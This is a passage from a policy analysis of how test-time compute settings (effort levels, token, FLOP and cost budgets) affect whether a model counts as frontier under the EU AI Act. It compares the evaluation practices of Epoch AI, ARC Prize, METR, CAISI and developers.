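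Parallel attempts that the same model merges are harder to classify. In recursive self-aggregation, for example, all the reasoning comes from one set of weights. A separate program starts the attempts, groups the answers and passes them back to the model, but it adds no knowledge. There is therefore a good argument for attributing the result to the model, especially if the provider sells the whole procedure as one of the model's modes. The argument is weaker if a test suite or a different model picks the final answer, since that component supplies information that the model being assessed lacks.

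Another company might build the same procedure around a rented model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Running a model many times involves no training, so the company would not meet this test however much the scores improved. Any legal consequence for the model would fall on its original provider, which may not know about the procedure.

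Some products route requests between several models, for example by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large reasoning model, so the overall score does not come from any single model. If the two models come from separate pretraining runs, each needs its own evaluation, and the product's score would be a poor reference value because it is not clearly "recorded in" either of them. If the same provider developed both from one pretraining run, however, they are parts of one model under paragraph 23. The router then works much like an automatic effort control, and the combined score could reasonably count.

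If a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system on the market, the Commission considers the model to be on the market too, so the duties still apply even if the provider sells only the system.

### The Code of Practice

The Code's safety and security chapter discusses test-time compute far more explicitly. It describes one way providers of models with systemic risk can meet their extra duties. Signing is voluntary, and the chapter does not apply to other general-purpose models.

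Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out everything a model can likely do. Adapting test-time compute is the first example in a list that also includes tools and fine-tuning. The elicitation must at least match what relevant malicious users could achieve and also reflect how customers are expected to use the model. A test at the default setting would therefore fall short if a malicious user could run the model at a higher one.

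Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires enough compute for long runs, parallel execution and repeated tests, but the Code gives no figure for the test-time budget. When signatories report their results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, they must describe how they elicited the model and how its scores compare across evaluation settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how one developer adapted test-time compute by using flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and reporting results for five attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

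More test-time compute can also require a new assessment after release. Measure 7.6 lists an "increase in inference compute" among the changes that can make a signatory's risk report out of date. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before selling a mode that uses more compute if that mode materially undermines its earlier safety case.

The Code lets a signatory reduce some of its duties if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already been assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The signatory therefore has an incentive to test the new model at a modest setting, as does a provider that contests its classification.

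Appendix 2.2 does not expressly require equal settings, but it offers some protection against unequal ones. Signatories must leave a safety margin for measurement error and consider known differences in the models' "affordances", a term that includes access to computational power. For such comparisons, the glossary defines a model as a single version. Its examples are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, so it is unclear whether each effort level counts as a separate version.

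None of this binds a provider whose model falls outside the systemic-risk category. If the Commission accepts scores at a modest setting as proof that a model is not at the frontier, the Code's requirement to test it at a higher setting no longer applies. The Commission could still use the Code's standard when classifying the model, but the guidelines don't require it to.

### Has the law changed since 2025?

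When the Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models. In their statement, which accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold and exploring others based on capability.

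The EU amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 51 has not changed since its adoption, according to Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which its publisher checked against the EU's consolidated text. Annex XIII also appears unchanged. The recitals in Holistic AI's *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explain amendments on matters such as high-risk systems, new prohibitions and the AI Office's powers, but none mentions a change to the designation criteria.

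Because the Article is unchanged, we also know that no delegated act has moved the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could add benchmarks through a separate act without changing the Article's wording, but it had not done so when it issued the guidelines. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggested a method to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

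## Which settings do existing comparisons of models use?

The AI Act leaves open which settings to use, and organisations that compare models have chosen different ones. Some publish each model's best score across effort levels, while others publish a score for every level or give agents a fixed number of tokens. Only the method Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the Joint Research Centre is meant for the Act's own test, and it doesn't specify an effort level or a token limit.

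### A benchmark score for high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine a candidate model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compare it with a reference model's score. If the candidate scores at least as high, they consider it to have high-impact capabilities.

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. The tester starts with a table of many models' scores on every benchmark and puts the benchmarks on a common scale. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single weighted sum can capture most of the variation between models. This sum, the first principal component, serves as the measure of general capability. In a trial with four benchmarks it captured 69% of the variation, and the formula was

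Score = 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH Level 5 − 5.25.

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of many subjects, MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. An average model in the trial scores zero.

The cut-off was 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only as an illustration, and considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices by July 2025. In practice, the regulator would choose the reference model, and would update the benchmarks, cut-off and testing instructions every six months.

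To save effort, the proposal screens out weaker models in steps, using thresholds that are also illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others must score at least 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH Level 5 to move on to the remaining benchmarks, which could include coding tasks for agents. A poorly chosen reasoning setting can therefore end the assessment at the first step, before the model reaches the tests where longer reasoning might help it most.

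For question-and-answer benchmarks, the tester asks the model to reason step by step, gives it no worked examples and sets its temperature to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 1, the model picks tokens according to the probabilities it has computed, without adjusting them. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs of each of the other benchmarks.

These instructions are nearly complete for a model like GPT-4o, which has no effort control and writes fairly short answers. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought whether or not the tester asks for one, and the length of that chain depends mostly on the effort level. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came first in the trial, has several effort levels, but the results don't include the level the testers used.

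For agent tasks, the proposal requires only basic tools: a command line, Python and a way to edit files. Hobbhahn and colleagues reason that the harness need not bring out each model's best performance, because the test only has to find "relative capability differences". Their argument is about the harness, but it would also apply to reasoning effort if all models gained equally from it, because their order would then stay the same. However, extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the mock AIME by 42 points, and GPT-4o has no such setting. Using a modest common setting for reasoning effort therefore shrinks the lead of reasoning models over other models.

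Modest settings have practical advantages. Hobbhahn and colleagues want to drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They expected MMLU-Pro to stay useful longer under simple conditions than with elaborate prompts and several attempts per question. They also suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task at max effort on the Artificial Analysis index, and at that rate $1,000 would pay for fewer than 40 tasks. A limit on the cost of testing can therefore rule out the highest settings even if the protocol has no rule against them.

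### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored below much weaker models

The trial covered 33 models, nine of which reached the cut-off. DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, came 31st.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
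| Llama 2 7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. They call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures and warn that it may contain similar faults they have not identified.

The GPQA result confirms their explanation. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, and R1 would be very unlikely to score as low as 7.1% if it had answered most of them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later measured R1 at 72.6% on GPQA and 87.5% on MMLU-Pro. If R1 was equally accurate on the questions it completed in the trial, it completed only about one in ten GPQA questions.

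Replacing only those two results in the formula raises R1's score from −2.66 to 0.46. That is still below the cut-off, but the same fault probably affected the mathematics and programming results. If R1 did as well as V3, the model it was built from, on those two benchmarks, its score would be about 2.7, the third highest in the trial.

The comparison with Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, depends on an implausible score. Its 73.3% on MATH Level 5 is slightly higher than o1-preview's result, and without that score it would have ranked below R1. The comparison with V3 is more informative because the Commission's guidelines treat V3 and R1 as one model. V3 cleared the cut-off comfortably, but R1, the more capable version, would have failed the first screen.

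Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested how robust the ranking is. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the benchmark results changed the order of about 4% of the pairs of models, and removing any one benchmark had a similar effect. But these tests do not cover an error like the one in R1's score, because random noise raises some scores and lowers others, while a tight token limit only lowers scores, mainly those of models that reason at length. Judging by CAISI's figure, the limit lowered R1's GPQA score by about 65 points.

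A protocol that doesn't state a token limit still has one, because the testing software or the company running the model applies its own. In this trial the fault was obvious because R1's score was absurd. If a limit had truncated one in eight of V3's answers on each benchmark, V3's score would have fallen from 1.83 to about 0.9, just below the cut-off, and perhaps nobody would have noticed. A provider that wanted its model to score below the cut-off could set a low limit and still follow the written instructions, although the proposal includes other measures against deliberate underperformance. Recording how many answers reached the limit would expose the problem, whether it was accidental or deliberate.

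### The best score at any setting

Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the upper end of what each model can do. For each benchmark, it takes a model's highest score across effort levels and the companies that run the model for users. The index currently covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of the benchmarks to be included.

Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, roughly

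expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the table of results, so it can compare two models that took different tests, provided that other models link the tests. It first adjusts the results for random guessing and for known errors in the questions.

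Taking the best score keeps a faulty run from lowering a model's index score. If one tester had set R1's token limit too low and another had not, the index would use the better result. A provider also can't lower its model's index score by publishing extra results at low effort.

However, the index value may not describe any setting that a user could choose. A model might do best at "max" on mathematics and at "high" on a coding benchmark, and the index would combine the two results. The rule also slightly favours models tested at many levels. If a model performs equally well at five levels and chance moves each result by about 2 points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A model with only one result gets no such advantage.

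Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME and eight times on MATH Level 5, which limits the effect of chance in its own tests. But the index also uses outside leaderboards and scores that developers report for their own models. Epoch AI notes that other testers often do not disclose their prompts and temperatures, which makes differences between published scores hard to explain.

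The best-score rule also depends on product names, because Epoch AI combines results only for models with the same name and release date. OpenAI's "pro" versions have had separate index values, so their results have not raised the values of the standard models. Under the EU guidelines, a standard model and its "pro" version would normally count as one model if they came from the same pretraining run.

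Epoch AI previously gave some settings separate entries. Epoch AI's *o1 (high)* gives a score of 141 for o1 at high effort, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1 (27k thinking)* gives the same score for Claude Opus 4.1 with up to 27,000 reasoning tokens. A regulator can use separate entries to see how much a setting matters, but must still decide which entry represents the model. Artificial Analysis still publishes a score for each effort level. It also limits the number of output tokens and sets the temperature to 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others, unless the developer recommends another temperature.

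### Scores with their costs

ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels and publishes the score and cost for each. Each score comes from a single run. For every new model, it writes a configuration file that states the reasoning levels and token limits, and it publishes the testing software. Its policy is to explain why if it leaves out a level, for example because requests at high levels time out more often.

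ARC Prize's leaderboard plots scores against cost per task at retail prices. In its 2025 results for ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 5.9% with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, and o3-pro scored 4.9% at high effort. Scores this close are weak evidence of which model is better, but ARC Prize also reports that o3-pro cost $7.55 per task, about 15 times as much as Sonnet 4. A regulator could use such a chart to compare two models at the same cost or by their best scores alone.

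Retail prices are an imperfect measure of test-time compute because they include the developer's profit margin. If a developer halves its prices, its model moves to a better position on the chart even though it uses as much compute as before.

ARC Prize's policy also limits the cost of an evaluation run to $10,000. A model with cheaper tokens can use more of them within this limit. At o3-pro's later price, the larger of the two o3 preview runs that OpenAI requested would have cost about $456,000. The current limit evidently does not apply to every result ARC Prize publishes, since GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $10,000 each.

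### Token budgets for agents

METR tries to give each agent enough tokens that a larger budget would make little difference. It measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it expects the agent to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take an expert eight hours or more.

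According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a suitable harness. It then runs the agent six times on each test task, within token and time limits, and uses all six results to estimate how often the agent succeeds. An agent that solves a task in one of six runs therefore gets much less credit than it would under parallel sampling, where one success is enough. Finally, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens.

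The limits can differ between models. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. To see whether these budgets were sufficient, the researcher plotted each agent's score at smaller budgets, counting runs unfinished within each budget as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness had not clearly levelled off, so the researcher measured that agent again with 32 million tokens.

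Giving models different budgets can be fair, because once two agents have both stopped improving, extra tokens for one hardly change the comparison. The procedure also guards against the fault that affected DeepSeek-R1. But it can't set a budget for an agent that keeps improving up to the largest budget evaluators can afford, which could happen on tasks like the UK AI Security Institute's cyber exercises. METR also doesn't report costs with its time horizons, so an agent that needs many tokens can look as good as one that needs few.

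### US government comparisons with Chinese models

CAISI's reports come closest to the comparison in the AI Act, because they measure how far a model is behind the most advanced ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The report lists each model's reasoning level: "max" for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

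CAISI used a statistical method similar to Epoch AI's to combine the results. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds. CAISI ran all the models at high reasoning levels, so a low effort setting for DeepSeek V4 Pro cannot explain a gap this large.

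For agent tasks, CAISI gave the models the same budgets: 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified, and a million on a cyber benchmark and on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the unit as

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens.

Total input counts text again each time the model reprocesses it at a later step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 tokens of new material, and has a total input of 20 million tokens. It uses 669,000 weighted tokens: 200,000 for writing, 69,000 for new material and 400,000 for total input. That is over the budget for SWE-bench Verified, and repeated input accounts for more than half of it. An agent that keeps its working context short can write more within the same budget.

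At a high effort level, a fixed token budget may cut off a model that reasons at length. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' and gives token budgets as one likely reason. The budget therefore affects how close a candidate appears to the frontier, even if every model has the same one.

CAISI otherwise tries to give each model favourable conditions. It runs Chinese models on its own servers with the token limits, temperature and maximum thinking that their developers recommend. For GLM-5.2, it also used the developer's own prompt for mathematics, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. To rule out configuration errors, it first reproduced the developer's published results on two benchmarks. Such a check would have revealed the problem with DeepSeek-R1 in the Joint Research Centre trial. For the American models, CAISI switched off safeguards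 outside the model so that blocked requests would not lower their scores.

The limits vary with the task. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, agents could send up to 300 messages per task. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a simulated attack on a company network, using a standard limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the strongest American models completed 28.5.

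CAISI's cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar capabilities. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, counting only the tasks that both models solved. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.5, which is more capable, so the report does not show how much that model's lead costs.

### Developers' launch tables

A developer that announces a new model chooses the settings for its own table of results and sometimes lists them in a footnote. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it said it had run all the evaluations at "Extra High" effort and had let the model condense long conversations. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 generally follows a similar rule, except for one Gemini 4 Carbon result at medium effort.

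A regulator can learn from such footnotes which setting the developer selected, but not how many tokens the model used. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, with both models set to medium effort. The new model scored higher with 30% fewer reasoning tokens, so the two models used different amounts of compute at the same setting.

According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". This claim is about efficiency and doesn't show whether the Claude models would do better with more tokens. In its own tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

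The table compares the rules. The last column gives the likely effect of each rule, not the evaluator's intention.

| Evaluator | Rule for the setting | Cost shown? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | Step-by-step prompt, temperature 1, one or three runs; no effort level or token limit | No | Models with short answers, and providers that want a low score |
| Epoch AI | Best result on each benchmark at any effort level | Not in the index | Models that do well at high effort or have many published results |
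| Artificial Analysis | Separate score for each effort level | Yes | Developers, which can quote whichever level suits them |
| ARC Prize | Several reasoning levels, one run each | Yes, per task | Models that need few tokens or have low prices |
| METR | Token limit that can vary by model, then a check that it was sufficient | No | Agents that need long runs |
| CAISI | High or maximum effort, with a common budget on most agent tasks | Only against a similar American model | Agents that work with few tokens |
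| Developers' launch tables | Developer's choice, sometimes in a footnote | Varies | The developer's own model |

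## Can two models be tested on an equal budget?

A tester could give the candidate and the reference model the same test-time budget, so that neither provider could gain by using a larger one for its own model. The tester would have to choose what to hold equal, though, because two models that use the same number of tokens can differ greatly in FLOP, money or time. The size of the budget also matters, because one model may lead at a small budget and the other at a large one.

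### Effort labels

The simplest rule, running both models at "high" or both at "max", can still let one use far more tokens than the other. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that both models scored 53 at max effort on the version of the index then in use. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote almost three times as many output tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra (78,000 against 27,000), at a cost of $7.63 against $3.26.

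Labels also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a level, "xhigh", between "high" and "max", and the model also thinks more at the higher levels than Opus 4.6 did. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "none" as a level for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, and advises developers who used the older level "minimal" to start with "low". A legal rule that named a level could therefore change in meaning with each release.

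### Tokens

A token budget is more precise, but companies split text into tokens differently. When Anthropic changed its tokenizer for Opus 4.7, the same input produced 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. At the upper end, a budget of 100,000 new tokens holds as much text as about 74,000 old ones.

Models given the same token limit also don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers, because the lower limit had been cutting them off. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left more than 99% of the answers unchanged, and the average answer grew by 2.9 tokens.

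Models sometimes exceed the token limit. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested models on general questions with a stated limit of 2,048 tokens. On GPQA, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1,714 tokens and scored 47.0%. xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast averaged 5,459 tokens, presumably because the limit did not cover its hidden reasoning, and scored 81.8%. Testers also can't always set the amount of reasoning directly. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an error if a request sets a reasoning budget in tokens.

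Some providers hide the reasoning or return only a summary, so an outsider can't check the token count against the text. Counting would become even harder if models did more of their reasoning in internal vectors that never become text. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) studies models of this kind and counts their hidden steps together with their written tokens. Counting only the hidden steps would also be misleading. In one example, the model took a single hidden step and then wrote out three calculations.

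### FLOP

The main weakness of a token budget is that a small model needs less computing for each token. Suppose one model has 40 billion active parameters and writes 60,000 tokens, and another has 200 billion and writes 15,000. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, they use

2 × 40 × 10^9 × 60,000 = 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP

2 × 200 × 10^9 × 15,000 = 6 × 10^15 FLOP.

The smaller model writes four times as many tokens using 20% less compute. If a tester limited both models to 15,000 tokens, the smaller one could use only a fifth as much compute as the larger.

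Attention can change which model uses more compute, because the compute it needs grows with the length of the text. If the smaller model has 60 layers with a width of 8,000, and the larger has 100 layers with a width of 12,000, the longer formula from Brown and colleagues gives about 8.3 × 10^15 FLOP for the smaller model and 6.5 × 10^15 FLOP for the larger, so the smaller model now uses about a quarter more. At the rate Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use for attention, the two totals are almost equal.

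Researchers can make such conversions when they know how a model is built. For example, *AgentTTS* (2025) defines one unit of compute as the amount a model with 3 billion weights needs to read a 128-token prompt and write a 64-token answer. It calculates how many answers a model of another size can write with the same number of FLOPs. A model with 70 billion weights would use about 23 units to read the same prompt and write an answer of the same length.

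Outsiders can seldom do this for closed models, whose developers rarely publish the number of active parameters. If an outsider only knows that a model has between 100 and 400 billion active parameters, the FLOP estimate is uncertain by the same factor of four. The design of the attention mechanism and the number of parallel attempts behind a "pro" mode add uncertainty. Even the parameter count may not be enough, because looped transformers pass each token through the same layers several times and so use more than two operations per weight. Artificial Analysis describes Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, as a looped transformer.

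### Money and time

A budget in dollars can be applied to models of any size, and anyone who runs a test can see what it costs. But a dollar budget can produce a different ranking than a token budget. In the Artificial Analysis comparison of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 15% more, because OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra.

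Prices don't track computing closely either. A model needs about the same number of operations to read a token as to write one, yet providers typically charge several times more for output, partly because writing one token at a time uses the chips less efficiently. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) found that letting a model think before a decision multiplied its FLOP by 2.3 to 4.4 but its price by 6.5 to 15. Small models can also cost more per FLOP, since some companies charge one price for every model below a certain size.

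The same work by a model can cost different amounts depending on how the provider prices it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a "Fast mode" runs the model about 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. GPT-6 Astra users get a 90% discount on input that the system has already processed and stored, so an agent's cost depends on how much text its harness can reuse.

Prices also change. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026, and Anthropic now charges $40 for Fable 5.2. A budget of $1,000 would buy 20 million output tokens from the first and 25 million from the second. An open model has no single price, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) notes that renting a model in the cloud and running it on one's own machines can cost very different amounts.

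Time is even less stable, because it depends on the hardware, how busy the servers are and the speed the customer pays for. An equal time limit also favours parallel sampling, because with enough chips a hundred attempts at once take little longer than one. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as other models on hard mathematics problems, but took at most about 10 times as long. An equal time limit would therefore have restricted the reasoning models much less than an equal spending limit. To measure time independently of hardware, a tester can count the passes through the weights that must run one after another, as *LLM-as-Jev* does.

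### When the leader depends on the budget

Zeng and colleagues ran several models on four sets of competition mathematics problems under different token limits. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models (K stands for about 1,000 tokens).

| Token limit | Step-3.5-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 25.8% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 4K | 53.4% | 28.3% | 58.6% | 21.0% |
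| 8K | 63.2% | 49.6% | 73.8% | 38.5% |
| 16K | 71.7% | 71.7% | 90.4% | 55.9% |
| 32K | 80.2% | 86.1% | 91.4% | 80.0% |

Step-3.5-Flash leads GLM-4.5-Air by 25 points at a 4K token limit, ties with it at 16K and trails by 6 points at 32K. An equal FLOP budget would not remove this reversal, since the two models have 11 and 12 billion active parameters. Scores at low limits partly reflect how soon a model finishes. At 4K, GLM-4.5-Air hit the limit on every AIME problem and solved none. At 32K it solved 83%, compared with 57% for Step-3.5-Flash.

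Small budgets can produce misleading rankings. In the same study, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained to reason briefly scored 62.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, scored 54.4%. Both averaged about 1,500 tokens per answer. But the Qwen model could write up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, whereas Gemini's answers seem to have been cut off at 2,048.

An equal token limit can also penalise a model for its effort level. Under the tight limits of this study, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80.0% of the AIME problems at low effort and 43.3% at max. That is a difference of 11 problems, though AIME has only 30. A fair test on an equal budget would have to let each model use the effort level that works best within that budget.

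The ranking of two models can also change with the amount spent. On Frontier-Bench, Claude Opus 5 reached 43.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4%, but The Decoder reports that Sol achieved comparable scores in the lower range for less money. Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern on its index in July 2026. Opus 5 had the highest score, but at lower effort levels it scored slightly below the GPT-5.6 models for the same cost.

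By September, Artificial Analysis had models from four companies on its cost-performance frontier, the set of models and effort levels that no other beats at the same or lower cost. Their scores ranged from 26 to 53, so the best model depended on how much a tester could spend. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort was on this frontier even though GPT-6 Astra had the same rounded score at less than half the cost. Fable's exact score must have been slightly higher, so it would lead only for testers with a large budget.

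In other comparisons the curves approach each other without crossing. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared two training methods on small Qwen models. On AIME problems, the method designed to save tokens led at limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but the gap was small at 12,288 and 16,384. One model can also lead clearly at every budget, in which case the choice of budget doesn't change the winner. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat every other model at any given cost on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

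### The case for and against an equal budget

An equal budget addresses the most obvious abuse, where a provider tests its own model at a modest setting but compares it with the reference model's best result. It also fits a relative test, because a small model that catches up with the reference model only by using far more compute would still be behind when both get the same number of FLOP. And a fixed budget makes the cost of testing predictable, so other testers can afford to repeat the comparison.

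The main objection to an equal budget is that the AI Act's definition concerns what a model can do and doesn't mention cost. A candidate that needs $50 for a task the reference model completes for $5 can still complete it, and an attacker with a valuable target would pay the difference. A fixed budget also favours models that suit it. A provider that knew the budget in advance could train its model to reason for slightly longer than the limit allows, so that it performs badly in the test but well in use.

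A larger budget weakens these objections, but once both models have stopped improving, their budgets no longer need to be equal. At smaller budgets, equality matters a great deal, but the scores understate what at least one model can do. An equal budget is therefore most useful for long agent tasks that evaluators can't afford to run until the agents stop improving. Even for those tasks, results at several budgets are more informative than results at one, because they show whether the models' ranking changes with the budget.

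### Which unit for which purpose?

| Unit | Most suitable for | What the provider would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Effort label | Recording the setting a tester used | Average tokens at each level on a standard set of tasks, for every version |
| Tokens | Comparing versions of one model, or models of similar size | Complete token counts, including hidden reasoning and discarded attempts, and any change of tokenizer |
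| FLOP | Comparing how much computing two models need for a result | Active parameters, attention design and number of parallel attempts, or a measured total |
| Money | Estimating what customers or attackers could afford | Dated prices, discounts, and token counts for each price category |
| Time | Tasks with a deadline | Hardware, speed mode and number of parallel attempts |

FLOP comes closest to measuring test-time compute, and the EU's AI Office could obtain much of the information it needs. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has an entry for inference compute, in FLOP, and the provider also describes the task measured, for example generating 100,000 tokens. If the entry for the model in the earlier example were 8 × 10^15 FLOP for that task, dividing by 100,000 would give 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, the amount expected from 40 billion active parameters. To see how compute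 grows with the length of the text, the Office would need figures for at least two lengths.

The form also records the model's size, but as total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so estimating its compute from the total would overstate it by a factor of about 18.

These entries are confidential. According to Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office receives them only if it requests them and they are strictly necessary for its tasks. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. The Office could therefore compare a candidate and a reference model in FLOP only if it requested figures from both providers, and outsiders could not check the result unless both providers published them.

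## Which setting should decide whether a model matches the frontier?

An equal budget stops either provider from gaining an advantage by using more resources, but the regulator still has to decide what the budget should represent. It could instead test each model at the setting most users get, at the highest setting its provider sells, or with the resources of a particular kind of attacker, or it could compare the models' scores over a range of budgets. These four rules can lead to different verdicts on the same two models.

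### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, and customers can buy all five settings.

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate, default | 60 | $0.20 |
| Candidate, high effort | 71 | $1.00 |
| Candidate, parallel sampling | 78 | $8.00 |
| Reference model, default | 72 | $0.90 |
| Reference model, highest | 76 | $3.00 |

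Although neither model's weights change, the candidate trails by 12 points when both models run at their default settings and leads by 2 when both run at their highest. A tester who spends about $1 on each task would find the two models nearly level, at 71 and 72.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five low-cost models extra attempts and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On 100 programming tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 93% at 2.8 cents per task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 91% with one attempt, at 2.5 cents per task. With two attempts and a program that kept the one that passed more of the example cases, it solved 97% at 5.2 cents per task.

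When gpt-oss-120b made three attempts and judged them itself, it solved only 69%, at 8.1 cents. Across the five models, this procedure scored 8.6 points lower on average than a single attempt. Keeping the first program whenever the judge returned no usable choice would have turned that loss into a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost.

In other fields, extra attempts were not enough to match Opus 5.5. They raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 77% to 87% on mathematics problems, but Opus 5.5 scored 95% for less money. On tasks that involve operating several apps, no low-cost model scored much above 50%, while Opus 5.5 scored 92.5%.

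### The default setting

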